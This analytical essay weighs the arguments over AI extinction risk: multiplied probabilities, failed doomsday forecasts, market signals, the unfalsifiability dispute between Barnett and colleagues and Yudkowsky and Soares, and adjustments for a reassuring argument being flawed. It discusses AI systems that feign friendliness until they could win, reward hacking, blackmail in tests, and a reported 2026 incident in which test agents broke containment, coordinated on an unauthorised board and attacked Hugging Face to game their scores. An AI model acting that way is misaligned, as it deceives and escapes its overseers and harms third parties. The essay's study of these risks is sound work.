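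A low forecast is much harder to justify when it comes from multiplying several moderate numbers, as Bentham's Bulldog does. He has to defend each number on the assumption that every earlier safeguard has failed, and his answer should stay the same when someone merges two steps or splits one. If he would give two steps 0.3 each, which multiply to 0.09, but would give 0.25 for the two together, his views are inconsistent, and he has to decide which figure he believes before anyone can rely on the product. Correcting for the double counting or for a shared cause could plausibly raise his estimate to between 4% and 7%. His reasoning supports an estimate of a few per cent, but not one given to a decimal place.

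Harms would replace the five steps with two: whether anyone builds superintelligence, and whether it turns out fine if they do. This leaves less room for multiplying middling probabilities, but choosing two steps also affects the result, since two even chances give 25% and five give about 3%. Using two steps would also hide where the two men disagree, which is the most useful part of the review. They differ most over whether models like Claude are already aligned or only look friendly because they are too weak to do much harm. Harms considers this the hardest of their disagreements to resolve, but researchers can at least test how such models behave as they become more capable.

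## Failed predictions, missing evidence and the charge of unfalsifiability

Estimates like the one by Bentham's Bulldog multiply probabilities that nobody can check against past cases. Many sceptics prefer to start from past predictions of the end of the world, which have all been wrong, and argue that predictions of an AI catastrophe are probably wrong too. Sceptics also ask why, if the danger is real, so little sign of it has appeared in financial markets or in the behaviour of existing systems. Some conclude that the forecast can't be tested at all.

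### The argument from past doomsday predictions

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) gives a recent version of the first argument. It lists the ways in which people have expected industrial technology to destroy civilisation: nuclear war, pollution, the exhaustion of resources, overpopulation, global warming and now AI. In steps, the argument goes:

1. People have repeatedly warned that some new development would destroy civilisation or humanity.
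2. None of those disasters has happened.
3. The warning about AI is of the same kind.
4. So the warning about AI is probably false.

It is hard to decide which past predictions count as the same kind. A reference class is the set of past cases used to set a starting probability for a new one, and the choice of class can change that probability greatly. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives 1/(n + 2) after n cases without it. A critic who counts 20 serious scientific warnings of catastrophe gets 1/22, or about 4.5%, while one who adds 480 religious prophecies gets about 0.2%. The first figure is higher than Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6%, so the record of failed predictions is a good reason to reject near certainty but may not be a reason to reject a forecast of a few per cent.

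*red teaming existential risk from ai* goes further and says that, because the base rate for human extinction is zero, any estimate should start from zero. Taken literally, this can't be right, because a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. By the same reasoning, nobody in 1960 could have expected a moon landing. It is more sensible to start with a low estimate, but how low again depends on the reference class. Humans have existed for roughly 3,000 centuries, which gives a chance of extinction of about 0.03% in the next one. That is good evidence that natural dangers such as asteroids rarely kill everyone. But humans have had nuclear weapons for only 81 years, and the same calculation gives a 1.2% chance of extinction in the next year alone. For superintelligence there are no past cases, so the calculation gives 50%, which reflects only a lack of evidence.

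After reading a thread that compared fears of AI to old fears about coffee, Scott Alexander tried on Astral Codex Ten to find a sound version of the argument that past false alarms discredit warnings about AI. He considered the principle that most technologies don't go wrong, but people also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. He then considered the principle that the world never ends, but the people who warned of those weren't predicting that everyone would die. The main thing these warnings have in common is that they failed, and cases picked because they failed will always show a perfect record of failure.

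Some predictions usually cited as failures came true. *the doomers were right* lists the familiar warnings that television would stop people reading, coffee shops would destroy the social order and machines would put textile workers out of work. Power looms did put handloom weavers out of work, although society as a whole prospered. This gives little support to forecasts of AI catastrophe, because a hand-picked list of true warnings is as biased as a hand-picked list of false ones, and nobody predicted that looms would cause human extinction. A fair test would collect the warnings from some past year, regardless of how they turned out, and count how many came true.

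Anyone who dismisses warnings because earlier ones failed will also dismiss true ones. Health officials feared a bird flu pandemic in 2005 that never happened, and swine flu in 2009 was milder than many had expected. Anyone who had learnt from this to ignore such warnings would have ignored the first reports of Covid-19. Other warnings can be mistaken for false alarms because people acted on them and prevented the harm. Chemists warned in the 1970s that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the worst damage was avoided.

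### What survivors can learn from surviving

Another problem with a record of survived dangers is that only survivors can compile it. Suppose 1,000 planets each face five dangers, and every danger has a 10% chance of killing everyone on the planet. About 590 planets survive all five, and their inhabitants can look back on five warnings of disasters that didn't happen. On another 1,000 planets the dangers were never real, but the inhabitants have exactly the same record, so survivors can't tell from the record alone which kind of planet they live on.

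Philosophers disagree about whether survival should still count as evidence. After five failed predictions in a row, someone who was equally likely to be on any of the 1,590 surviving planets would have a 63% chance of being on a safe one, a modest increase from 50%.

This does not excuse failed predictions of disasters that some people would survive. If overpopulation had caused starvation across the world, people would be alive to record it, so those who predicted it were wrong. The failed-doomsday argument is therefore strongest against the predictions that least resemble AI extinction.

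During the Cold War, Bertrand Russell argued that humanity faced extinction, a collapse into barbarism or the creation of a world government. Survivors would have noticed either of the last two, and neither has happened, so Russell was wrong and selection can't explain why. His reasoning was hard to answer at the time, but he missed a further possibility, that rival governments would keep their weapons and avoid using them for decades. Forecasters who divide the future of AI into a few outcomes can make the same mistake.

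### Arguments that nobody has refuted

Believers in AI risk sometimes treat the failure of counterarguments as evidence for their view. *The failure of counter-arguments argument* holds that each failed critique should raise a reader's belief in AI risk, because a successful one would have lowered it. It attributes 70% of the strength of the case to the failure of critiques and only 30% to the direct arguments for AI risk.

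Critics' failure to refute the case is evidence for it, but how much depends on how good the critics are. Suppose a reader begins at 50%. Able critics who studied the case would find a fatal flaw 60% of the time if it had one, and would wrongly seem to find one 10% of the time if it did not. Their failure should raise the reader's estimate to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or about 69%. If the critics were so casual that these chances were 10% and 5%, their failure should raise it only to 51%. The essay concedes that the most prominent people in AI had not yet made a really good attempt. It also says that rephrasing the case to escape each new criticism soon becomes easy, which ought to worry its author because a vague argument is just as easy to rephrase.

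In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), Alexander explained why he would not change his mind about the early Bronze Age, no matter how convincing an amateur's theory sounded. If false arguments in a field sound as convincing to him as true ones, then his finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true, and he is better off keeping his existing view. Many people are in this position when they read about AI.

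Participants in an online discussion once tried to list past ideas that most people had thought ridiculous but nobody had a good answer to. Germ theory, evolution and plate tectonics were on the list and turned out to be true. The list also included Thomas Malthus's prediction that population would always outrun food. His opponents turned out to be right, although for a long time they could say little more than that things would somehow be fine. The list is too short and too dependent on what people happen to remember to give a success rate, but it counts against dismissing an idea because it seems ridiculous or accepting one because nobody has refuted it.

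The participants also mentioned that physicists building the first nuclear weapons feared an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The idea would have sounded absurd to an outsider. The physicists calculated that the atmosphere would not burn, but nobody has such an equation for the goals of a superintelligence.

### Why believers do not bet against the market

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the investments of believers in AI catastrophe count against them. In *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), on the blog Marginal Revolution, he complained that when he asked whether they had considered betting on a fall in share prices, he heard only "first-order wrong" answers.

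The science writer Tom Chivers gave the usual reason for not betting against shares, even if you fear an AI catastrophe. He expects AI to boost the economy enormously, so the bet would probably lose money, and if the unlikely disaster came and killed everyone, the winnings would be useless. Cowen quoted this in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) and replied that a believer can keep their shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options. A put pays out if prices fall below a chosen level by a chosen date, and it is cheap when that level is far below today's price. Cowen says that in most of the bad scenarios a visible catastrophe comes well before the end, and the puts would pay out then. He suspects that people who still won't buy them don't really believe things will be that bad.

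Whether the puts are a good buy depends on the details of the forecast. Suppose a put pays 30 times its price in a crash, so that it breaks even if the chance of a crash that year is 1 in 30, or 3.3%, and suppose ordinary crashes have a 2% chance each year. Someone who estimates a 1% yearly chance of AI catastrophe, and expects a crash to come first in a third of cases, gets a total of about 2.3% and should expect to lose money. Someone who estimates a 3% yearly chance, and is sure a crash would come first, gets 5% and should buy. Cowen's challenge is fair only to the second person. It is also a poor test of sincerity, since few people who feared nuclear war arranged their savings around it.

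Many believers do invest according to their views, but they bet on markets rising rather than falling. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, says that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic financial advice. They told him to buy shares in Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and some recommend options that pay if the whole market rises sharply. He points out that for an investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. He finds it a little embarrassing for them that their position is so hard to distinguish from optimism.

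Cowen has a better argument in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024). Some people who expect catastrophe told him it would come as a complete surprise, because a deceptive AI would hide its plans. If so, he says, they are predicting that nothing before then will persuade even a few more investors. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), he asks why anyone should hold a view so strongly if the coming evidence won't convince anybody else. This is a fair challenge to anyone who is certain of catastrophe and expects no further signs of it.

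But investors could become convinced of the danger without share prices falling. Suppose a share is worth 100 if AI is an ordinary tool, and 300 if AI transforms the economy and people survive. An investor who comes to believe that AI will be transformative, with a 20% chance of killing everyone, should value the share at 0.8 × 300, or 240. This investor accepts the believer's whole case and will pay more than twice as much as before. They might even pay 300, because cash would also be worthless if everyone died.

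Direct bets have similar problems. A believer can't collect after an extinction, so the sceptic pays first and the believer repays more later if the world survives. Two readers tried to arrange such a bet in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of an essay by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu. The sceptic offered $1,000 upfront in return for $2,000 at the end of 2034, adjusted for the growth of world share prices. If money is worthless after a catastrophe, the bet suits only a believer who puts the chance of one by then above 50%. Someone at 20% would expect to repay 1.6 times what they had received, after allowing for that growth, and should refuse. The two also had to consider the risk that the believer wouldn't repay, which is unrelated to AI.

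### What interest rates suggest

Interest rates may be a better place to look than share prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that people save less if they expect to be very rich soon, and also if they expect to be dead, so either belief should drive up real interest rates (rates after inflation). In the textbook model the rate is roughly

r = ρ + θg + δ,

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. Real interest rates have tended to be higher when later growth was faster. Chow and colleagues put published estimates of when advanced AI will arrive into a model of this kind, which gave much higher rates than those in the market. They conclude that markets decisively reject its arrival within ten years.

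The formula also shows that rates are much more sensitive to growth than to extinction risk. A 20% chance of extinction spread evenly over 20 years is about 1.1% a year, which adds about 1.1 percentage points to the rate. With θ equal to 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 10% would add eight points. Low rates are therefore mainly evidence that investors do not expect explosive economic growth soon, and much weaker evidence about a danger that most forecasters spread over several decades.

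Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at bond yields around the dates of 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds, including inflation-protected bonds, fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, as judged by a crowdsourced forecast. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that this is puzzling, because yields should have risen if investors expected either abundance or extinction.

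The same finding has supported opposite conclusions. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) introduced an earlier version of the paper with the word "No", because in a simple model lower yields mean that investors expect less growth or think the extreme outcomes less likely. Andrews and Farboodi now say that investors may be taking transformative AI seriously. This is possible if the releases made investors less certain about future growth and so more eager to save. If news of faster AI progress can lower interest rates, low rates aren't clear evidence that investors reject the prospect of fast AI progress, which weakens the conclusion Chow and colleagues drew.

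### Who has the better forecasting record

Believers in AI risk have generally predicted AI's capabilities better than skeptics have. Pinker doubted improvements that arrived within a year or so, and the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. Yglesias says he profited from the advice to buy Nvidia.

The believers have a weaker record of predicting how AI would behave. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, point out that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or predict that systems this good at language and reasoning would be so easy to make friendly. Critics add that Yudkowsky expected clever algorithms to matter more than computing power. His defenders reply that better algorithms account for about half of recent progress.

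Engineers knew about reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, before Yudkowsky wrote about it, as a commenter shows on the forum copy of the Barnett and colleagues essay. Some of his admirers nevertheless credit him with predicting it. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. In 2004 another group rewarded a Lego robot for staying on a track, expecting it to complete the circuit, but it drove along one straight stretch and then reversed back.

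These examples somewhat reduce the credit Yudkowsky deserves, but they support one of his premises, that goals are hard to specify. Designers working with a toy bicycle and a one-line goal got behavior they hadn't intended, so the difficulty is real regardless of anyone's skill at forecasting.

Success in predicting AI capabilities, like success on the persuasion tournament's short-term questions, is no reason to trust believers in catastrophe about the goals a superhuman AI would have. The failed predictions of people who doubted that AI would improve also don't count against Barnett and his co-authors, who expect AI to become very powerful and think that developers can make it safe.

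### The case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*

Barnett and colleagues begin by complaining that critics keep telling them their work will destroy the world, but that the AI safety community has no standard argument for them to answer. They chose Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the closest thing to one, and found mostly parables. The chapter on why AI will have alien goals contains an 800-word dialogue between two extraterrestrials and a longer story about an imaginary company, but almost no research on real systems.

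They ask for a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals that makes some prediction about systems people can examine now. They don't ask anyone to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. If the theory predicts nothing until the day everyone dies, they say, no observation could count against it, which makes it unfalsifiable in practice. They therefore compare the book to theology, and say that even belief in a flat Earth, though also wrong, comes from observation.

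Present AI systems don't behave as the theory would lead one to expect. Millions of people use them every day, in situations their training never covered and with tools they have just been given, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. An online appendix to the book lists six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks, flattery, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are rare and recognisably human. If AI systems picked up human vices from human writing, that supports a theory that they have human drives rather than alien ones.

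Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour proves little, because developers trained the models until they behaved that way, and because most goals that could produce friendly behaviour would be deadly in a more powerful system. The best passage in the essay is the reply to this, which compares the models to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone. One could even say that most possible goals behind sharing cookies aren't generous, but nobody reasons this way about a coworker without specific evidence of a plot.

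The essay then criticises the book's comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains little information compared with the brain and none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts all the numbers that determine a network's behaviour. Barnett and colleagues think gradient descent is more like how a person learns. For example, someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably come to condemn it too.

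Their last argument, like Pinker's, is that developers can make AI safe by finding and fixing faults, as those who see AI as a normal technology also expect. They answer the claim that humanity gets only one shot by pointing out that there is a wide range between a powerless system and an all-powerful one. Microsoft is in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down but it can't take over the world. AI systems will pass through the same middle range, where they can sometimes resist control and people can still correct them. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI made its models far more obedient without any grand solution to alignment.

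### How believers answer

One reader of the forum copy of the Barnett and colleagues essay replied that the absence of a standard text was no excuse, because a critic can read several and answer the best version. This reader thought the case doesn't need alien goals, since a single human with overwhelming power would be dangerous too. Another reader objected that Yudkowsky and Soares do rely on alien goals, so removing them produces a different argument. Both are right, so the essay can refute the book's account of AI motives without refuting everyone who is worried about AI.

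LessWrong user S.K. replied to the essay line by line and made a similar point about human drives. He argued that AI systems with only human failings would still be dangerous, because humans have committed genocide and preventing it was never easy. He also disputed that the worst behaviour appears only when someone tries to provoke it, noting that the instructions behind the Grok episode merely told the model not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could support.

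On evolution, a third forum reader accepted that gradient descent reaches every part of a network but denied that this gives developers fine control. Developers choose a fairly simple score and a simple rule for adjusting the network, both of which would easily fit into a strand of DNA. If two networks with different goals would earn the same score in training, gradient descent cannot favor the safe one. The moneylending example is open to a similar objection. S.K. points out that societies have also taught that sex outside marriage is wrong, and people raised in them had it anyway. Barnett and colleagues show that evolution is a weak guide to what training will produce. This undercuts the argument from evolution but leaves open how reliably developers get what they train for.

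The comparison with cookies is a strong reply to anyone who treats the mere possibility of hidden motives as evidence for them, but it is less effective as reassurance. People trust a coworker's cookies because they have long experience of coworkers, including many who could have poisoned them and didn't. Nobody has any experience of AI systems that could have taken over and chose not to. A closer comparison might be a job applicant who has practised for a thousand interviews and been marked down each time for seeming unfriendly. The applicant may well be friendly, but a friendly manner in the next interview wouldn't show it.

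S.K. also explains why a theory about later systems may predict good behaviour from earlier ones. No existing model could survive without people or defeat them, so a model that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying. A misaligned system that understood its position would do its work and wait. On this view, the fault appears only when the system is strong enough to succeed, so developers who fix the faults they can see may never find it. S.K.'s example is *AI 2027*, in which an AI company improves its models step by step and fails to notice that one has become misaligned, because nobody can read its reasoning any more. The scenario is fiction, so it can show how repeated testing could fail but not how likely that failure is.

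This reply does reconcile the theory with the evidence. But if the theory predicts good behaviour from weak systems, its believers can no longer say they expected bad behaviour from the same systems, unless they specify how much of each the theory allows.

### How much good behaviour should count

We can state that requirement precisely using probabilities. Compare the theory that present training methods produce AI that will turn on people once it can win with the rival theory that they produce AI that remains acceptable. Suppose that, under the rival theory, there was a 95% chance that systems like today's would mostly behave well. The table shows how probable a forecaster should consider the first theory after seeing this good behaviour, depending on how probable they considered it before and how likely the behaviour was under that theory.

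| Chance of good behaviour under the theory | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 46% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 34% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 24% | 74% |

The middle column is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.95) in the second row and 0.3/(0.3 + 0.95) in the last. If S.K. is right that misaligned but weak systems would nearly always behave, then years of pleasant chatbots should hardly change anyone's estimate. If the theory implied that alien goals would keep showing through, as Barnett and colleagues think, the same years should cut an even chance to about one in four. Both sides can agree on every observation and still disagree about how much it should change the estimate, because they disagree about what the theory predicted beforehand.

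Believers can't choose a convenient probability for good behaviour after seeing the results. If their theory gave good behaviour a probability of 0.8, it gave bad behaviour 0.2. If a rival theory gave bad behaviour 0.05, then observing bad behaviour should raise an even chance that their theory is right to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05), or 80%. Bad behaviour can therefore count heavily for the theory while good behaviour counts only a little against it. But believers can't count the blackmail tests as confirmation and give the friendly chatbots no weight. The appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book says that its list of misbehaviour looks just like what their theory predicts, so they have to accept that the much longer list of occasions when nothing went wrong counts somewhat against it.

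The best evidence of what a theory predicted is what its supporters wrote beforehand, and Barnett and colleagues have a fair complaint on this point. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares have responded to each new finding by explaining that their views had always allowed for it. Whether those views changed or were vague from the start, readers have no advance prediction to test them against.

Some defenders answer that a prediction can only be tested against a rival one. They say that people who forecast catastrophe correctly predicted general systems that act on their own, when others thought AI would remain a set of separate tools. These forecasters have predicted nothing distinctive yet compared with Barnett and colleagues, who also expect such systems. But the opposing prediction that developers will find the faults and fix them is also compatible with almost anything that happens before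 the first AI strong enough to defeat humanity. The charge of unfalsifiability therefore weakens a claim of near certainty in either direction, and does less harm to anyone who admits to being unsure.

The theory is also at least partly testable. If weak systems behave well because they would gain nothing by misbehaving, they should behave worse when they think they have a real opportunity and nobody is watching. Researchers can create such opportunities and see what happens. S.K. thinks the best models probably know when someone is testing them, which would make a good result hard to interpret, though not a bad one.

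### The Hugging Face break-in as evidence

The break-in of July 2026 was close to a bad result, though nobody had planned it as an experiment. It began during a test of the agents' hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been unable to communicate had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and according to METR they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

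The incident is good evidence for some of the forecasters' premises. The agents pursued a goal by means their makers had not approved, many of them cooperated, and the barriers around them failed. Anyone who had lowered their estimate of the risk of catastrophe because present systems behaved well should raise it part of the way back.

The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems want power for its own sake. The agents were trying to do well in a test, and OpenAI had set them to work on hacking. Their behavior looks like a large and alarming case of reward hacking, which Barnett and colleagues had named eight months earlier as one of the more plausible future risks. How much they should change their minds depends on how likely such an incident was under their own view. Suppose it had a 40% chance of happening by mid-2026 if the theory of dangerous misalignment is right, and a 20%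 chance if their view is right. Starting from even odds between the two, they should now give the misalignment theory a 67% chance. If the incident had a 35% chance under their view, that figure should be only 53%. They had expected this kind of fault but, as far as their essay shows, nothing on this scale, so the right figure is probably somewhere between the two.

The break-in also fits poorly with S.K.'s explanation of good behaviour. Agents that understood their position and were waiting for a chance to take over would be unlikely to draw attention to themselves over a test score. These agents misbehaved long before they could have got away with it, as people who trust in gradual correction would hope. The break-in doesn't rule out a patient system in future, since these agents may have been too short-sighted to wait.

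Correcting a fault also requires somebody to notice it. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, a victim, disclosed it on the 16th, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's own report. If known incidents become rarer, developers may have fixed the cause, or the agents may have become better at hiding what they do, and the count alone would not show which. To tell the difference, developers would have to leave openings that they secretly monitored, and check whether newer models used them less often than older ones.

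## How strong a counterargument must be when extinction is at stake

A reader convinced by a reassuring argument about AI still has to allow for the chance that it is wrong. If a mistake could kill everyone, that chance may account for most of the remaining risk, though it would matter little if the stakes were low.

### The chance that a reassuring argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include that chance in a calculation. They were writing about safety reports for physics experiments such as the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. A safety report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. The probability a reader needs is

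P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if unsound) × P(unsound).

In their example, a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's reasoning has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The reader's overall estimate of the chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

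Arguments about AI are much less secure than that. Suppose an argument puts the risk of extinction at 0.1%, and a reader is 80% confident that it is sound. If it fails, the reader would put the risk at 20%. The total is

0.001 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0408,

or about 4%. To get below 1%, the reader's confidence in the argument would have to exceed about 95%.

Lowering the argument's own risk estimate would hardly reduce the total. If the estimate were one in a billion, the total would still be 4%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme example of a physicist who had analysed the collider's safety and spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of the physics behind the number, so a reader learns almost nothing from the last thirty zeros.

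The overall risk depends heavily on what the reader would estimate the risk to be if the argument failed. The table gives the overall risk when the argument's estimate is 0.1%.

| Confidence in the argument | Risk if it fails: 2% | Risk if it fails: 20% | Risk if it fails: 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1% | 10% | 30% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 4.1% | 12% |
| 95% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

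The figures in the column headings are inputs to the formula. A critic who thinks the case for extinction was never any good could reasonably choose 2%, and a counterargument held with 80% confidence would then bring the risk below 1%. Choosing 20% already concedes a good deal to the forecasters. So the calculation can't establish a risk by itself, but it does limit how far a reassuring argument can lower the risk, depending on how reliable the argument is.

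### How much confidence an argument deserves

Ord and colleagues suggest checking an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because his theory omitted the heat produced by radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. Calculation errors are also common, even when lives depend on them. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that 1% to 2% of doses are wrong.

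The same questions apply to AI. Barnett and his co-authors argue that training shapes an AI much as upbringing shapes a person. A reader might be 90% confident in that theory, 90% confident that it would hold for systems far more capable than today's, and 99% confident in any arithmetic used to reach a final number. Although each figure seems generous, their product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 80%, which is too low to bring the risk below 1% in the example above.

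A critic can do better by offering a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If a reader is 80% confident in each of two independent arguments, the chance that both fail is 4%. If the risk is 20% when both fail, the total risk falls to about 0.9%. Physicists defended the Large Hadron Collider this way. They first argued that any black holes it made would evaporate. If some didn't, they should keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays would then make black holes as dangerous to the Earth as the collider's, and the Earth has survived. If black holes could also lose their charge, any kind able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

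Arguments about AI are rarely so independent. A critic might argue that developers will fix faults as they find them, and that governments will step in after a near miss. Both arguments assume that AI will improve gradually enough for people to react. If there is a 10% chance that it won't, there is at least a 10% chance that both arguments fail, and the total can't be lower than 2%.

### The same test for arguments that predict doom

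Ord and colleagues point out that the adjustment lowers very high estimates as well as raising very low ones. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 99%, a reader is 70% confident that it is sound, and the reader would put the risk at 10% if it failed. The reader's overall estimate is then 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 72%. For that estimate to stay above 95%, the reader's confidence in the argument would again have to exceed about 95%. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need an argument about as secure as the one a critic would need to get below 1%, and they too are reasoning about systems that nobody has built.

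Some people object that this method would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a mechanism by which a dropped pencil could do so, and that keeping hold of it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two possibilities cancel out. With AI there is at least a proposed mechanism, and it gives a reason to expect more danger from building superintelligence than from not building it. Anyone who thinks the mechanism is nonsense should say so, because that objection lowers the estimated risk even if the reassuring argument fails.

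They also accept that their paper might be wrong. Even if there were a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% chance that they shouldn't would raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

### Action thresholds

Whether 4% is high or low depends on what somebody proposes to do about it. The action threshold of a precaution is the probability of disaster above which the precaution is worth its cost:

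threshold = cost of the precaution ÷ loss it would avert if disaster were otherwise certain.

The loss averted is the total loss multiplied by the share of the risk that the precaution removes. In the following table, extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 units. All the figures are invented.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of risk removed | Loss averted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 0.1 | 5% | 50 | 0.2% |
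| Compulsory testing of new models | 2 | 20% | 200 | 1% |
| Worldwide ban | 150 | 50% | 500 | 30% |

At a 90% risk of extinction, the ban, testing and research are all worth their cost, and the ban is the best of them. It averts an expected loss of 450 units at a cost of 150. If a critic brings the estimate down to 10%, the ban averts only 50 units and is no longer worth its cost. Testing still averts 20 units at a cost of 2, and research averts 5 at a cost of 0.1. The critic has made an important case against the ban but has not shown that governments should do nothing. To show that, the critic would have to bring the estimate below 0.2%, or show that the research wouldn't work.

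Governments also have to compare precautions with each other, and a drastic policy is harder to justify when a decent cheaper one is available. If a ban would replace testing, for example, it costs an extra 148 units and averts an extra 300 if a catastrophe would otherwise occur, so it is the better choice only when the risk is above about 49%.

### How much spending Charles Jones's model justifies

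In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) used ordinary cost-benefit methods to put numbers into such a calculation. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person. For comparison, Jones cites Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

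People's willingness to pay is only part of the answer, because the money also has to reduce the risk. Jones's rough formula for spending, as a ratio to consumption, multiplies three things: how effective spending is, how large the risk is, and how much people value the rest of their lives. Using cautious figures, he gets

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

The 0.01 means that spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

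Jones's full model assumes a single 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Because everyone's life is at stake, that much spending is worthwhile even though it only cuts the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. In an earlier version of the paper, he halved the risk to 0.5% and still got 8.3% of GDP. Neither result gives any weight to future generations.

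The effectiveness of spending is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has data on how much a billion dollars would reduce extinction risk. Jones therefore tries many values. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones ran 10 million simulations, in which the best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP. In about a third of them, the best level was zero, either because the risk was negligible or because spending reduced it too little. Jones concludes that the right amount is probably at least 1% of US GDP, or over $310 billion a year, which is far more than anyone spends now.

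With his main assumptions, his equation also implies that spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 0.24%. If spending were a tenth as effective, the threshold would be about 2.4%. A critic can therefore accept the risk estimate and still oppose the spending by arguing that it would be less effective. The commenter who told Chappell that researchers can't study a technology that doesn't exist was making this sort of objection, which could matter as much as an argument that the risk is ten times lower.

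Jones assumes that people will build advanced AI whatever happens, so his figures apply to efforts to make it safer and can't be used to judge whether a ban would be worthwhile.

### Risks that nobody can quantify

Many critics would reject these calculations because nobody knows what probability to put into them. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the most careful version of this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, as insurers do, or by relying on a well-tested theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have records of thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Extinction by AI has neither kind of support, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement, and in the persuasion tournament their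 estimates differed by a factor of more than 100.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimate of extinction risk is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overestimates the probability of every event less likely than that, sometimes enormously. Yet detecting the difference would take about 100 million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another. A forecaster could therefore be excellent at predicting elections and still exaggerate the risk of extinction a thousandfold, and nobody could tell from their record.

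They hold that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that limits the release of AI models has to explain why to the people who lose out, and it can't do that just by citing a forecaster's 10% risk estimate.

This is a good undercutting objection to such numbers and to the formula from Ord and colleagues. A model can't be used to estimate the chance that it is itself wrong, so the 80% confidence in the earlier example is a guess. But leaving out the possibility of error amounts to setting that confidence at 100%, which is a worse guess. *Big bang, low bar* adds that people often have to act on rough judgements. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had no large trials, but they had evidence of damaged seals from earlier flights. That evidence was closer to the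 event they feared than any evidence available for superintelligence.

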